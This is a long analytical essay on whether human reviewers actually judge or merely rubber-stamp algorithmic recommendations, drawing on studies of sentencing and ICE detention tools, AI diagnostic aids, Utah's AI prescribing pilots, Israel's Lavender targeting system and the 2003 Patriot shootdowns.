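Virginia uses a risk tool at sentencing, where judges may consider much more than the chance of another crime. The state wanted to keep about a quarter of its nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison to free up space for violent ones. In 2002 it introduced the tool statewide for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offenses who would otherwise have been recommended for jail or prison. If someone's score is low enough, a box labeled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" is checked on the cover sheet of the judge's paperwork. Alternative punishment usually means probation or a shorter sentence.

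*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that judges followed fewer than half of these recommendations. The tool still had some influence. Offenders who scored just low enough to get the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who just missed it.

Virginia's judges often overrode the risk tool to spare young offenders it rated as high risk. Being under 30 adds 13 points to the risk score, while having served five or more previous terms in jail or prison adds only 9. That weighting may be reasonable as prediction, because young people reoffend more, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. The tool raised the incarceration rate of offenders under 23 by 4 percentage points relative to older ones. In Stevenson and Doleac's simulation, full compliance would have raised it by 15 points.

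In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac conclude that the judges departed from the risk scores systematically, and suggest that the judges had objectives besides preventing reoffending. An evaluator who looked only at reoffending would count many of these decisions as mistakes, although they were corrections by the judges' own standards. These decisions are some of the clearest evidence in this literature that reviewers were deciding for themselves.

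Judges can also override scores in biased ways, and a biased decision can be as much a judge's own as a fair one. In the courts where the tool had the most influence, judges were more lenient toward white offenders with high scores than toward Black offenders with the same scores.

Someone other than the judge may have decided some of Virginia's overrides, though. Nearly nine in ten felony convictions came from guilty pleas, and prosecutors often negotiated the sentence with the defense, with the risk score already available. The judge then approved or rejected the deal. If the parties agreed on a jail term for a low-risk offender, the records show a judge departing from the tool, even though the judge may only have approved a prosecutor's proposal.

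In Virginia, a risk tool's influence on judges seems to have declined over the years, whereas we would expect it to grow if judges gradually stopped checking for themselves. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) reports an even faster decline in a large Texas county that introduced a risk tool all at once. The use of bonds that require no money rose by 6.5 percent and pretrial detention fell by 8.5 percent, but neither effect lasted more than two months.

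Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence does not suggest judges rely too heavily on these tools. They add that nearly all of it comes from the United States and that researchers need to follow judges for longer. The tools' fading influence is only partly reassuring, because it could mean that judges had stopped looking at the score. A judge who ignores the score may still rubber-stamp someone else's recommendation. The review describes a 1975 study in which judges said they weighed many factors when setting bail but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation.

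### The tool that stopped recommending release

For many people facing deportation, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) decides whether to detain them while their cases continue. Since 2012 its officers have used a tool that combines database records with an interview and rates each person's danger to the public and risk of flight as low, medium or high. Koulish and Evans (2021) explain in *Punishing with Impunity* that the tool could originally recommend release, detention with the option of bond, or detention without bond, or it could leave the choice to a supervisor. A supervisor reviewed every recommendation and made the final decision. ICE removed the bond option from the tool's recommendations in 2015.

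On June 5, 2017, ICE removed release from the tool's possible recommendations as well. It also cut by two-thirds the number of cases the tool referred to supervisors without a recommendation, so the tool now recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten. Officers could still choose release because ICE had limited only what the tool could recommend, so they were freer than the reviewer in the agenda-setter model.

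Officers made little use of that freedom. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman 2025) compared decisions shortly before and after the change. Releases, including releases on bond, fell from about 10 percent of decisions to about 5 percent. Officers overrode recommendations to detain only slightly more often than before, and supervisors became more likely to overrule them when they ordered a release against the tool's advice.

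Before the software change, officers almost never overrode a recommendation to detain, either because they agreed with it or because they deferred to it. The change helps to separate these explanations, because the people ICE arrested are unlikely to have changed overnight.

ICE released about 100 of every 1,000 people it processed just before June 5 and about 50 of every 1,000 just after, while the override rate hardly moved. If officers and supervisors had been applying their own standards, they would have kept releasing about 100 per 1,000. The override rate would then have risen sharply, because many of those releases would now have gone against the tool. If staff had been following the tool, releases would have fallen and the override rate would have stayed low, as happened. The steady override rate is therefore evidence that staff deferred to the tool, though it might look like consistent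 judgment.

The ICE change shows how the same staff responded when the recommendations got worse by the standards of their own recent decisions. An override rate alone doesn't show this, because it only measures how reviewers responded to the recommendations they happened to get. The change worked like a test in which errors are planted to see whether reviewers catch them. Nobody caught them, and about 50 in every 1,000 people were detained who would probably have been released if their cases had been decided a few days earlier.

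However, while the tool could still recommend release, officers overrode that recommendation well over half the time. Koulish and Evans see a punitive culture among ICE officers, who resisted efforts from above to limit detention. On that view, officers approved detention because they wanted it, not because the tool recommended it. This may be true of many cases, and an officer who had reasons for wanting a particular person detained could well be an author of that detention. But the officers' preferences presumably didn't change overnight either, so they don't explain the 50 lost releases, where the tool's recommendation decided the outcome.

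The drop has two other possible explanations. ICE changed the tool's flight-risk scores along with its recommendations, and Hausman could not measure their effects separately, so some officers may have believed the higher scores. Others may have taken the new software as an instruction from management to detain more people. Hausman describes the change as an ICE policy decision carried out through software. An officer who detains someone because the agency seems to want it has decided to obey, which is different from judging that the person is likely to flee. The managers who removed the option of recommending release have a better claim to have authored the extra detentions.

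### Why officers deferred more than judges

Hausman compares the ICE officers with criminal judges and knows of no other setting in which reviewers virtually never overrode a tool's recommendation to detain. The table adds the Wisconsin trial to his comparison. The studies define overrides differently, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Reviewers | Lenient recommendations overridden | Harsh recommendations overridden |
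|---|---|---|
| Bail judges, mid-Atlantic city | 12% | 54% |
| Bail judges, Dane County, shown the score | 11% | 48% |
| Sentencing judges, Virginia | 57% | 27% |
| ICE officers, before June 2017 | Well over half | Almost none |

In all four places, reviewers rejected roughly half or more of the recommendations that went against usual practice. The mid-Atlantic court released 83 percent of defendants, and its judges often rejected recommendations to detain, while ICE detained about 90 percent of people, and its officers often rejected recommendations to release. Even a high override rate can therefore come partly from habit, if reviewers reject whatever looks unusual.

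Even when recommendations agreed with usual practice, judges refused between 11 and 27 percent of them, while detention officers refused almost none. "Rubber-stamping" is therefore an accurate description of how the officers approved detention, but not of how American criminal judges in general treat recommendations.

Hausman suggests that the officers' lack of independence may explain this. Unlike a bail judge, an ICE officer needs a supervisor's permission to release someone against the tool's advice, and supervisors gave it less often after June 2017. It is doubtful that such an officer holds a veto, because the officer can only ask a supervisor to stop a detention. The supervisor would be the author of the decision under the plain veto criterion.

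An officer who expects to be overruled also has little reason to reject a recommendation to detain. This is another case of anticipated reactions, but here they discourage the reviewer from refusing, whereas before they restrained the proposer. The officer may have read the file carefully, concluded that the person should be released, and approved detention because refusing seemed pointless.

Independence is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because judges respond to recommendations too. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. The judges and officers also worked under different rules. The law in the mid-Atlantic city directs judges to release most defendants, so refusing to detain someone is expected of a judge there but not of an officer.

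ICE could test this explanation by announcing that, for one month, supervisors would not reverse any release an officer ordered. If releases rose back toward 10 percent, officers had probably been holding back their own judgments for fear of being overruled. If releases stayed near 5 percent, that fear was probably not what had kept them from refusing.

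## Whether clinicians override diagnostic aids when the aids are wrong

Court records seldom show which recommendations were bad. Medical researchers can measure overrides more directly by giving clinicians deliberately wrong recommendations in cases with a known diagnosis and counting how many accept them. This shows roughly how often clinicians catch errors, although most of the clinicians in these experiments know that a mistake won't hurt anyone.

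### Wrong diagnoses from a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a summer 2025 experiment with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using the usual reference works and, if they chose, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

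Three other physicians graded the reasoning without knowing which group an answer came from. Participants given unaltered advice averaged 84.9 percent and those given some wrong advice averaged 73.3 percent, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The first group ranked the correct diagnosis first 90.5 percent of the time, compared with 76.1 percent for the second.

Those averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the errors lowered accuracy only in the other three, physicians still named the right diagnosis in about 62 percent of the cases with wrong advice, or about 54 percent using the adjusted gap. They therefore seem to have resisted the bad recommendations more often than not, although some may never have opened them. Anthropic's testers did much worse, stopping fewer than one dangerous command in seven. The physicians had twelve minutes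 per case and had to write out their own diagnosis, which is harder to do by reflex than clicking "approve".

The lower scores might reflect only the ordinary effect of bad information, not deference to machines. A doctor who receives lab results from a mislabeled tube will also diagnose badly, and that isn't automation bias. The trial can't separate the two explanations because all the advice came from the same model. Researchers would have to give some physicians the same wrong diagnoses and attribute them to an experienced colleague. If physicians followed the machine more often than the colleague, they would be deferring to machines in particular. The trial also needed a group that received no advice. Sound advice probably helped the physicians who received it throughout, so part of the 14-point difference may come from help the others missed rather than harm from the errors.

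In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers attributed the same incorrect advice either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent in both cases, which suggests that physicians are no more susceptible to bad advice when they think it comes from AI.

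Whether a physician authors a diagnosis depends less on whether the advice came from a machine or a colleague than on whether the physician treated it as evidence or as a substitute for thinking. A physician who copies a diagnosis without examining the patient hasn't judged the case, even if the diagnosis came from a colleague. A physician who weighs a wrong report against the patient's symptoms and is misled by it still authors the diagnosis, just as a judge who believes a convincing liar still authors the verdict.

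Someone who weighs advice should rely on it less after learning it is unreliable. Researchers could test whether physicians do this by labeling each recommendation as reliable or unreliable and occasionally mislabeling one. A physician who weighs the evidence would sometimes accept advice labeled unreliable because the symptoms clearly supported it, while one who defers to the label would reject it.

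### Physicians who saw the label fail

A physician who sees only one written case may have little evidence against a wrong recommendation. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians would use such evidence when they received it repeatedly. The analysis covered 223 people, recruited online, who said they worked as doctors. They decided whether to give an unproven drug to each of 60 fictitious patients with a made-up disease, and after each decision they immediately saw whether the patient recovered. An AI system had supposedly labeled each patient as either highly sensitive or less sensitive to the drug. The labels were uninformative, because the drug worked no better for patients labeled highly sensitive than for the others.

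In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70 percent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it. Physicians gave it to 89 percent of the patients labeled highly sensitive but only 56 percent of the others. About five fewer patients recovered for every ten left untreated, so trusting the label reduced recoveries among the others. In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug did nothing, and 70 percent of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still gave it to 78 percent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37 percent of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 0, but their ratings averaged 68 for patients labeled highly sensitive and 47 for the rest.

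The label affected what the physicians had a chance to learn. In the second experiment, the average physician treated 23 or 24 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and would have seen about 16 of them recover, which would make the drug appear to work. Only six or seven went untreated, too few to show that patients did just as well without the drug. Bail judges have a similar problem, since they never learn how the people they detain would have behaved if released. The shortage of untreated patients can't be the whole explanation, though, because physicians left about 19 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients untreated, and those patients recovered just as often as the treated ones.

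A physician could defend trusting the label, because hospitals usually test such systems on far more than 60 patients and doctors learn to follow established protocols unless they have a strong reason not to. Vinas and colleagues never told the physicians whether anyone had validated the system, and they think most probably assumed that someone had. They also warn that the task was artificial, with no patient histories and only two options. The experiments are therefore weak evidence that physicians are careless, but better evidence about whether a veto is effective. The physicians were free to ignore the label and saw the outcomes that discredited it, yet on average they kept using it. In the first experiment, neither their general attitude toward AI nor how reliable they thought this system was measurably affected how often they gave the drug.

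### Radiologists and experience

Radiologists have taken part in many of these experiments, partly because researchers can show the same image to novices and experts. In a 2023 experiment that Sánchez describes, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product but which the researchers had made up. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

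In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. Some of the AI's findings were false alarms, such as a harmless variation in a blood vessel marked as an aneurysm. The study reports how often readers rated the scans with false alarms as unremarkable.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly: right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly: wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated unremarkable: no AI | Brain scans rated unremarkable: false alarm from AI |
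|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% | 63% | 23% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% | 60% | 47% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% | 63% | 63% |

In both studies, wrong output misled experienced readers less, but only the very experienced readers of brain scans seemed unaffected, and that result rests on just 30 ratings. The difference may be due to how easily a reader can check the output. A mark on a blood vessel shows the reader where to look, and an expert can recognize a harmless variation. A suggested BI-RADS rating covers the whole image, so checking it takes nearly as much work as rating the image from scratch. Sánchez proposes a similar explanation for why AI has helped doctors more with detecting things in images than with open-ended diagnosis, but no one has tested it directly.

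The mammography figures probably exaggerate what happens in clinics, where far fewer than 12 in 40 suggestions are wrong. Another simulation produced a lower figure. According to a summary of *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation*, six breast radiologists showed automation bias in 36 percent of the cases in which the AI's output was deliberately misleading, and in about 17 percent when the AI also displayed an explanation. Explanations don't reliably reduce the bias. Sánchez cautions that a persuasive explanation can increase trust without helping the doctor tell correct output from incorrect output.

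### When the AI misses something

In both of those studies, the AI displayed something the reader could reject. A tool can also be wrong by showing nothing, which leaves the reader no recommendation to reject. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Automation bias in action*, using a commercial AI product and ten readers from the UK's breast screening program with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined 60 cases unaided and, six weeks later, examined them again with the AI's marks. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed and 14 healthy cases in which it raised a false alarm.

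For cancers that the AI missed, readers' median detection rate fell from 71 percent unaided to 39 percent with the AI. Eye-tracking showed that they fixed their gaze slightly less often when examining those images with the AI. But for healthy cases that the AI falsely flagged, readers correctly cleared 39 percent with the AI, up from 21 percent unaided. If they had simply followed the AI, they should have done worse on those cases too.

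Low scores may explain part of this. The product marks any region that scores at least 10 out of 100 for suspicion, and AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy case with marks scoring between 10 and 35. Six of the ten readers flagged that case unaided, but only two did with the AI, perhaps because the low scores reassured readers. Readers may also have become less willing to flag anything on the second reading, which would produce both more missed cancers and fewer false alarms. The unaided reading always came first, so the study can't separate the effect of the AI from other changes between the two sessions.

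A clinician who only decides whether to reject an AI's findings won't catch a cancer that the AI misses. To find it, they have to search the image as they would without the AI. Similarly, if a tool recommends release because it has no record of a recent threat against a witness, the magistrate has to review the case independently to discover the threat.

When a reader changes a rating, the final rating doesn't show why. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents for their reasons. When residents changed a rating after seeing the AI's output, they were about as likely to say it had pointed out something they had overlooked as to say they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, they mostly cited trust in the AI. A resident who looks again and sees the mass has made the new rating their own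 in a way that a resident who defers to the AI's score has not, even if both record the same rating. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, advises trainees to form their own reading before opening the AI's and to write a short note whenever the two disagree, which would leave a record of the difference.

None of this means that patients should avoid AI-assisted screening. Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to AI-supported reading or to the standard practice of having two radiologists read each mammogram. Sánchez reports that 6.4 cancers were detected per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group, compared with 5.0 in the other group, with no loss of specificity and 44 percent less reading work. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common. The trial shows that radiologists and AI work well together,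 but it doesn't show how often the radiologists caught the AI's mistakes. If the AI misses little, a department can find more cancers than before even if its radiologists rarely catch what it misses. The results are a reason to use the system, but they don't make the radiologist the author of each reading.

### Alerts that clinicians click past

Doctors can also fail to benefit from correct advice. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 doctors worked through complex cases using either the usual reference works alone or those works plus GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model. Their median scores were almost the same, 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, although the model alone scored 92 percent. The doctors may have prompted it badly or dismissed the right answer because it contradicted their first impression, but the trial didn't test either explanation.

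Dismissal is much easier to observe with medication alerts. When a doctor orders a drug, the hospital's software checks it against the patient's record and may interrupt to warn of an allergy or a dangerous combination. The doctor can change the order or click past the warning. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* notes that doctors sometimes override more than 90 percent of such alerts, and that frequent false alarms can turn overriding into a habit. *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists' Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems* cites studies with override rates between 49 and 96 percent, but found that physicians using one Saudi system overrode only 22 to 29 percent.

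Even when doctors override most alerts, they may still be following much of the advice. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that physicians at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 92 percent of 7,098 warnings about drug combinations. The most common reason they gave, in 33 percent of overrides, was that they would monitor the patient as recommended. In another 27 percent, they said they would adjust the dose as recommended. The software recorded these as overrides because the doctors kept the orders, even though they claimed to be following the alerts' advice. Picking a reason from a menu takes one click, so it is weak evidence that anyone monitored the patient.

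Clinicians are also right to ignore many alerts. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one meant for staff admitting patients to the hospital that also appeared when an outpatient doctor opened a patient's record. Experts can review overrides and count how many were appropriate, but a high share can come from bad alerts instead of good judgment. Sánchez reports that when outside researchers checked a widely used warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, only 12 percent of its alerts were correct. If a doctor dismissed every alert without reading it, the experts would count 88 percent of those overrides as appropriate, even though the doctor had also dismissed every correct warning.

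This doctor's catch rate and false override rate are both 100 percent. Like rubber-stamping, this habit involves no judgment about the recommendation, since the doctor would refuse the alerts even if they were all good. So an override rate, whether high or low, is not proof of whether the doctor authored the decision.

A doctor who dismisses drug alerts out of habit has already chosen the drug before the alert appears, so the prescription may still be the doctor's own decision. A magistrate who signs detention orders unread has made no such earlier decision. Even so, the doctor hasn't decided whether the drug is worth the risk the alert described. If the patient later has an allergic reaction, the doctor can explain why they chose the drug but not why they prescribed it despite the allergy.

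Clinicians' overrides of a more specific alert look like real decisions. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain anti-inflammatory painkillers. Clinicians overrode 37 percent of the alerts overall, but 60 percent when the patient had taken one of these painkillers before and only 4 percent when the patient had not. They overrode 30 percent of alerts about patients with the slowest metabolism, compared with 39 percent for the intermediate group. Earlier use doesn't prove that a drug is safe, so some of these overrides may have been mistakes. But the clinicians' decisions varied with facts about the patient, which wouldn't have happened if they had been clicking by habit.

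### What agreement could show in Utah's prescribing pilot

In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot that will eventually remove the physician's veto. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported that the state had allowed an AI system from the company Nolla Health to write first-time acne prescriptions. Patients upload photos of their face, and the system chooses from a list of approved topical treatments. For the first 100 patients, a physician must approve each prescription before it is issued. For about the next 500, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and physicians review them daily afterwards. After that, physicians review a sample every week.

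Only the first stage gives the physician a veto over the prescription. In the second stage, the patient may already be using the cream by the time a physician reviews the prescription. The physician can still stop the treatment, but that is a new decision. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim legal liability for harm from the system's output. This helps settle who is liable for a bad prescription without implying that a physician wrote it.

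ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports the company's statement that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of the system's recommendations in earlier cases. If the pilot's physicians disagreed 4 percent of the time, they would refuse about four of the first 100 prescriptions, and the chance of their refusing none would be about 2 percent. Approving all 100 would therefore suggest that something had changed. The new patients might be easier to treat, the system might have improved, or the physicians might be reviewing less critically than the earlier clinicians did.

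A perfect record would also be weak evidence against rare mistakes. Even if the physicians caught every bad prescription, 3 percent of the system's prescriptions could still be bad, because at that rate 100 cases would include none about 5 percent of the time. An error that affects one patient in 500 would probably not occur in the first stage. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* quotes the company's medical adviser, who points to more than 10,000 cases tested beforehand. Those cases could reveal much rarer errors, but they can't show how carefully the physicians in the pilot are reviewing prescriptions.

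In its *Regulatory Relief Process*, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy expects companies to compare how often reviewers disagree with the AI to how often human reviewers disagree with each other. This is a sensible way to interpret agreement. Suppose two physicians independently choose different acne treatments for 8 percent of patients. An AI that always picked the most popular treatment would disagree with each physician about half as often, or 4 percent of the time. If the physicians rejected only 1 percent of its prescriptions, the most likely explanation would be that seeing its choices had influenced theirs. This can happen even when reviewers are careful, because acne often has several reasonable treatments, and a physician may approve one they wouldn't have chosen.

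In a separate Utah pilot, an AI system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. The state's *Healthcare AI*, an update for the medical licensing board, reports that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. But Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and that the company's own physicians supplied the data. Utah has since started an independent review.

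Agreement is even harder to interpret when a pilot's progress depends on it. PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients* describes a third pilot, which can move to its next stage only if physicians agree with more than 98 percent of the first 250 renewals, so they can disagree with at most four. A physician who approved every renewal unread would let the pilot advance, while a careful physician who found five bad renewals would hold it back. The rule therefore protects patients only if someone also checks the physicians' reviews.

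Nolla could learn much more from its first 100 patients by having physicians choose a treatment from the approved list before they see the AI's choice. It could also include a few recommendations that dermatologists had already judged unsuitable, because a physician must approve every prescription at this stage and the company could intercept any planted ones. If the physicians' own choices mostly matched the AI's and they refused the planted errors, they would be in much the same position as the magistrate who tested a tool on 300 old cases. They could then decide, on grounds of their own, to let the system prescribe for mild acne, and that policy would be theirs even though they never saw most of the patients it covered.

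## Human approval in automated targeting

No armed force appears to publish how often its staff override the targets a system recommends, or how many of those targets were bad. The evidence comes from interviews with unnamed officers, official inquiries into accidents, press reports about an unpublished investigation, and experiments with civilian participants. It can show how a particular review went wrong, but not what share of bad recommendations reviewers catch, so their catch rate can't be compared with that of radiologists or physicians. An army that bombs the wrong house may also never learn who lived there, so mistakes are discovered less reliably than in a hospital.

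### Twenty seconds per target

In April 2024, the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on a system called Lavender that the Israeli army used to find suspected militants in Gaza. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) relies on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who said they had worked with AI targeting during the war that began in October 2023.

According to these officers, Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. Anyone who scored above a threshold became a potential target. The list peaked at about 37,000 people, but its length depended on the threshold. A senior officer whom the article calls B. said the army attacked at a lower threshold on days when it ran short of targets.

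At first, officers used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of its targets by hand and found that it had correctly identified a Hamas affiliation in 90 percent of them. The army then let officers adopt its lists without examining the intelligence behind them. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. He mainly confirmed that the person was a man, which he could tell from a voice. He felt he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Officers still had to assess how many civilians a strike would be expected to kill, but sources said that in the early weeks the army generally allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

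If the 10 percent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people did not belong on it even by the army's own criteria.

The hand check resembles the magistrate's test of a risk tool on 300 old cases. Whoever ordered it and accepted the result made a judgment about Lavender, and can claim to have authored the policy of following it. But the check measured Lavender's accuracy at one threshold. Lowering the threshold adds people who look less like known militants, and B. said that under broader definitions the system began to flag police officers and civil defense workers. Whoever set the policy would have needed a new sample to know how often Lavender was wrong about the people added.

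B. was more like the magistrate whose county bought the tool and told everyone to use it. Sources said the army asked them to treat Lavender's output as an order. B. still defended the system, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism far more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Even if he is right that grieving officers would have chosen worse targets, that is a reason to give officers' judgment a smaller role in the decisions, so it can't also show that the decisions expressed their judgment.

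Another officer said that when the pace of attacks fell, he added about 1,200 people, on his own initiative, to a system that tracked when targets came home. He later thought of this as a serious decision. He was much more clearly the author of it than B. was of the approvals, because nobody had recommended it to him. But he added the people as a batch, and can hardly have judged each person individually.

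### What a check of sex can catch

The army assumed that the military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women, so a woman on the list was probably there by mistake. Listening to the person's voice is a quick and fairly reliable way to check for that kind of mistake.

The officer's check fails in most other cases. B. said that a common error occurred when a militant gave his phone to someone else and Lavender marked the new user. An officer listening for a man's voice would stop the strike if the new user was the militant's wife, but approve it if the new user was his son or brother. The system made the same mistake in both cases, and whether the officer caught it depended on the new user's sex, not on the officer's diligence.

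Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 people on the list are there by mistake, and that 10 of those 100 are women. The check removes the 10 women and leaves the 90 men, so its catch rate is 10 percent. If the army's assumption is correct, the false override rate is zero, and anyone who reviewed the overrides would find them all justified.

Repeating the check doesn't help, because a second or tenth officer who listens to the same 90 voices will also hear 90 men. A second opinion is useful when reviewers miss errors independently, since two reviewers who each miss half of the errors would together miss only a quarter. Giving each officer two minutes instead of 20 seconds wouldn't help either, because it would only make them more certain that the voice was male.

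If a software fault had replaced Lavender's list with random adults from Gaza, about half would have been women, and B. would have noticed within minutes. He would not have noticed if the fault had produced a list of random men. B. could therefore effectively veto one kind of error, but he was rubber-stamping the most important claim, that the man was a militant.

### The Israeli reply

The Israeli military rejected the report. Its statement, which The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denied that the military uses AI to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It also said that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" under the military's directives to verify that each target is lawful.

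If analysts did what the directives require, many of them authored their decisions. But a directive is weak evidence of what they did. The denial about prediction is also hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture that +972 Magazine obtained. In it, the head of an Israeli military AI center described a system that ranked people by their resemblance to known militants, with staff setting the threshold. He also said that "people of flesh and blood take the decisions".

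The officers' accounts also have weaknesses. The report dates the general approval of Lavender's lists to about two weeks into the war, but one source said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only for the first week or two. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, cautions that outsiders can't fully assess the claims unless the military gives them access to its systems.

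In *Expedient or Reckless?*, an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, the war crimes researcher Christopher Elliott (2024) thinks both sides may be largely right. He suggests that the military was describing what the tools were for and how staff were supposed to use them, while the officers were describing what staff did in the first weeks of the war. On this account, the military built the tools to help analysts, but under pressure to retaliate quickly, staff came to use them to validate targets.

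Elliott supports this by citing the pace of the bombing. Israel announced that it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of its air campaign, or 36 an hour. Elliott estimates that perhaps ten military lawyers were available to review targets at any one time, and finds it implausible that they could have reviewed them diligently at that pace.

The pace in that calculation is compatible with careless review, but the case for careless review depends mainly on what the officers said. Ten lawyers sharing 36 targets an hour would have almost 17 minutes for each one, 50 times as long as B. said he took. As Elliott acknowledges, the army had probably validated some of those targets before the war. The 100 hours also ended more than a week before the reported approval of Lavender's lists.

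Elliott also reports a claim by the Israeli legal scholar Tal Mimran that lawyers and commanders sometimes reject targets the machine proposed. Without numbers, this shows only that the override rate was above zero. Reviewer B in the earlier example also overrode some recommendations, without opening a file.

A former military lawyer named Cox gave more useful testimony in a comment under the article. He had reviewed thousands of targeting files and said that his objections had several times prevented a strike that would have killed civilians. He criticized Elliott for trusting anonymous sources and argued that a commander can act lawfully without a lawyer reviewing every file. His experience was in Afghanistan, at a time when there were far fewer targets than in Gaza in October 2023. His testimony is good evidence that someone who knows what to look for can have an effective veto, but it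 doesn't show that the staff using Lavender had one.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Investigators have examined an older case much more thoroughly. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US units operating the Patriot, an American air defense system that tracks objects by radar and fires missiles at incoming threats, shot down two friendly planes and killed three crew members. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the Army Research Laboratory, explains that the system had misclassified a British Tornado as a radar-homing missile and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The two planes made up 18 percent of the 11 supposed threats that US units fired on.

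The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, concluded that the Patriot's operating procedure was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the system's software. That approach would suit a heavy missile attack, in which a crew that stops to think may fire too late. But in Iraq, nine ballistic missiles threatened the areas Patriot units were defending, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same skies.

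Those numbers help explain how operators could trust the software so much when its warnings were so unreliable. The software misclassified two planes in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000, and an operator who knew only that figure would think it nearly infallible. But operators had to decide only about the few objects that the software called threats, and two of the 11 they fired on were friendly. A reviewer needs to know how often the system's recommendations are bad, which can be very different from its overall error rate.

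The record doesn't show what share of mistaken engagements the operators stopped, because it includes only the occasions when a unit fired. They may have stopped others that aren't in these totals.

Hawley argues that the causes of the shootdowns long predated the war. Army tests had repeatedly shown that the software could misclassify aircraft, but operator training didn't cover this. Crews practiced routines in a culture that emphasized "trusting the system without question". Nobody had taught them what a misclassified plane would look like on their screens, so they had little chance of developing the alarm bells that Pettit describes.

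Patriot operators also had few ways to check what their screens showed, and may sometimes have had none. The Defense Science Board found that the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and that Patriot batteries often had weak links to other radars.

The general who commissioned Hawley's study had complained of the operators' "lack of vigilance", but Hawley warned against blaming them too much, since they had largely done what the Army trained them to do. He traced their behavior to earlier decisions by engineers, trainers and commanders. His is one of the few official accounts that do not treat the nearest operator as a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame when a larger system fails.

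Under the veto criterion, the operators authored both shootdowns if they had the means to stop them. Hawley's standard is stricter. He wanted soldiers to be the ultimate decision makers, and wrote that "uncritical acquiescence to the automated system's recommendations" did not amount to effective control. By that standard, an operator who weighed a track's speed and path and wrongly concluded that it was a missile would be an author of the mistake, but one who fired because the system labeled it a missile would not.

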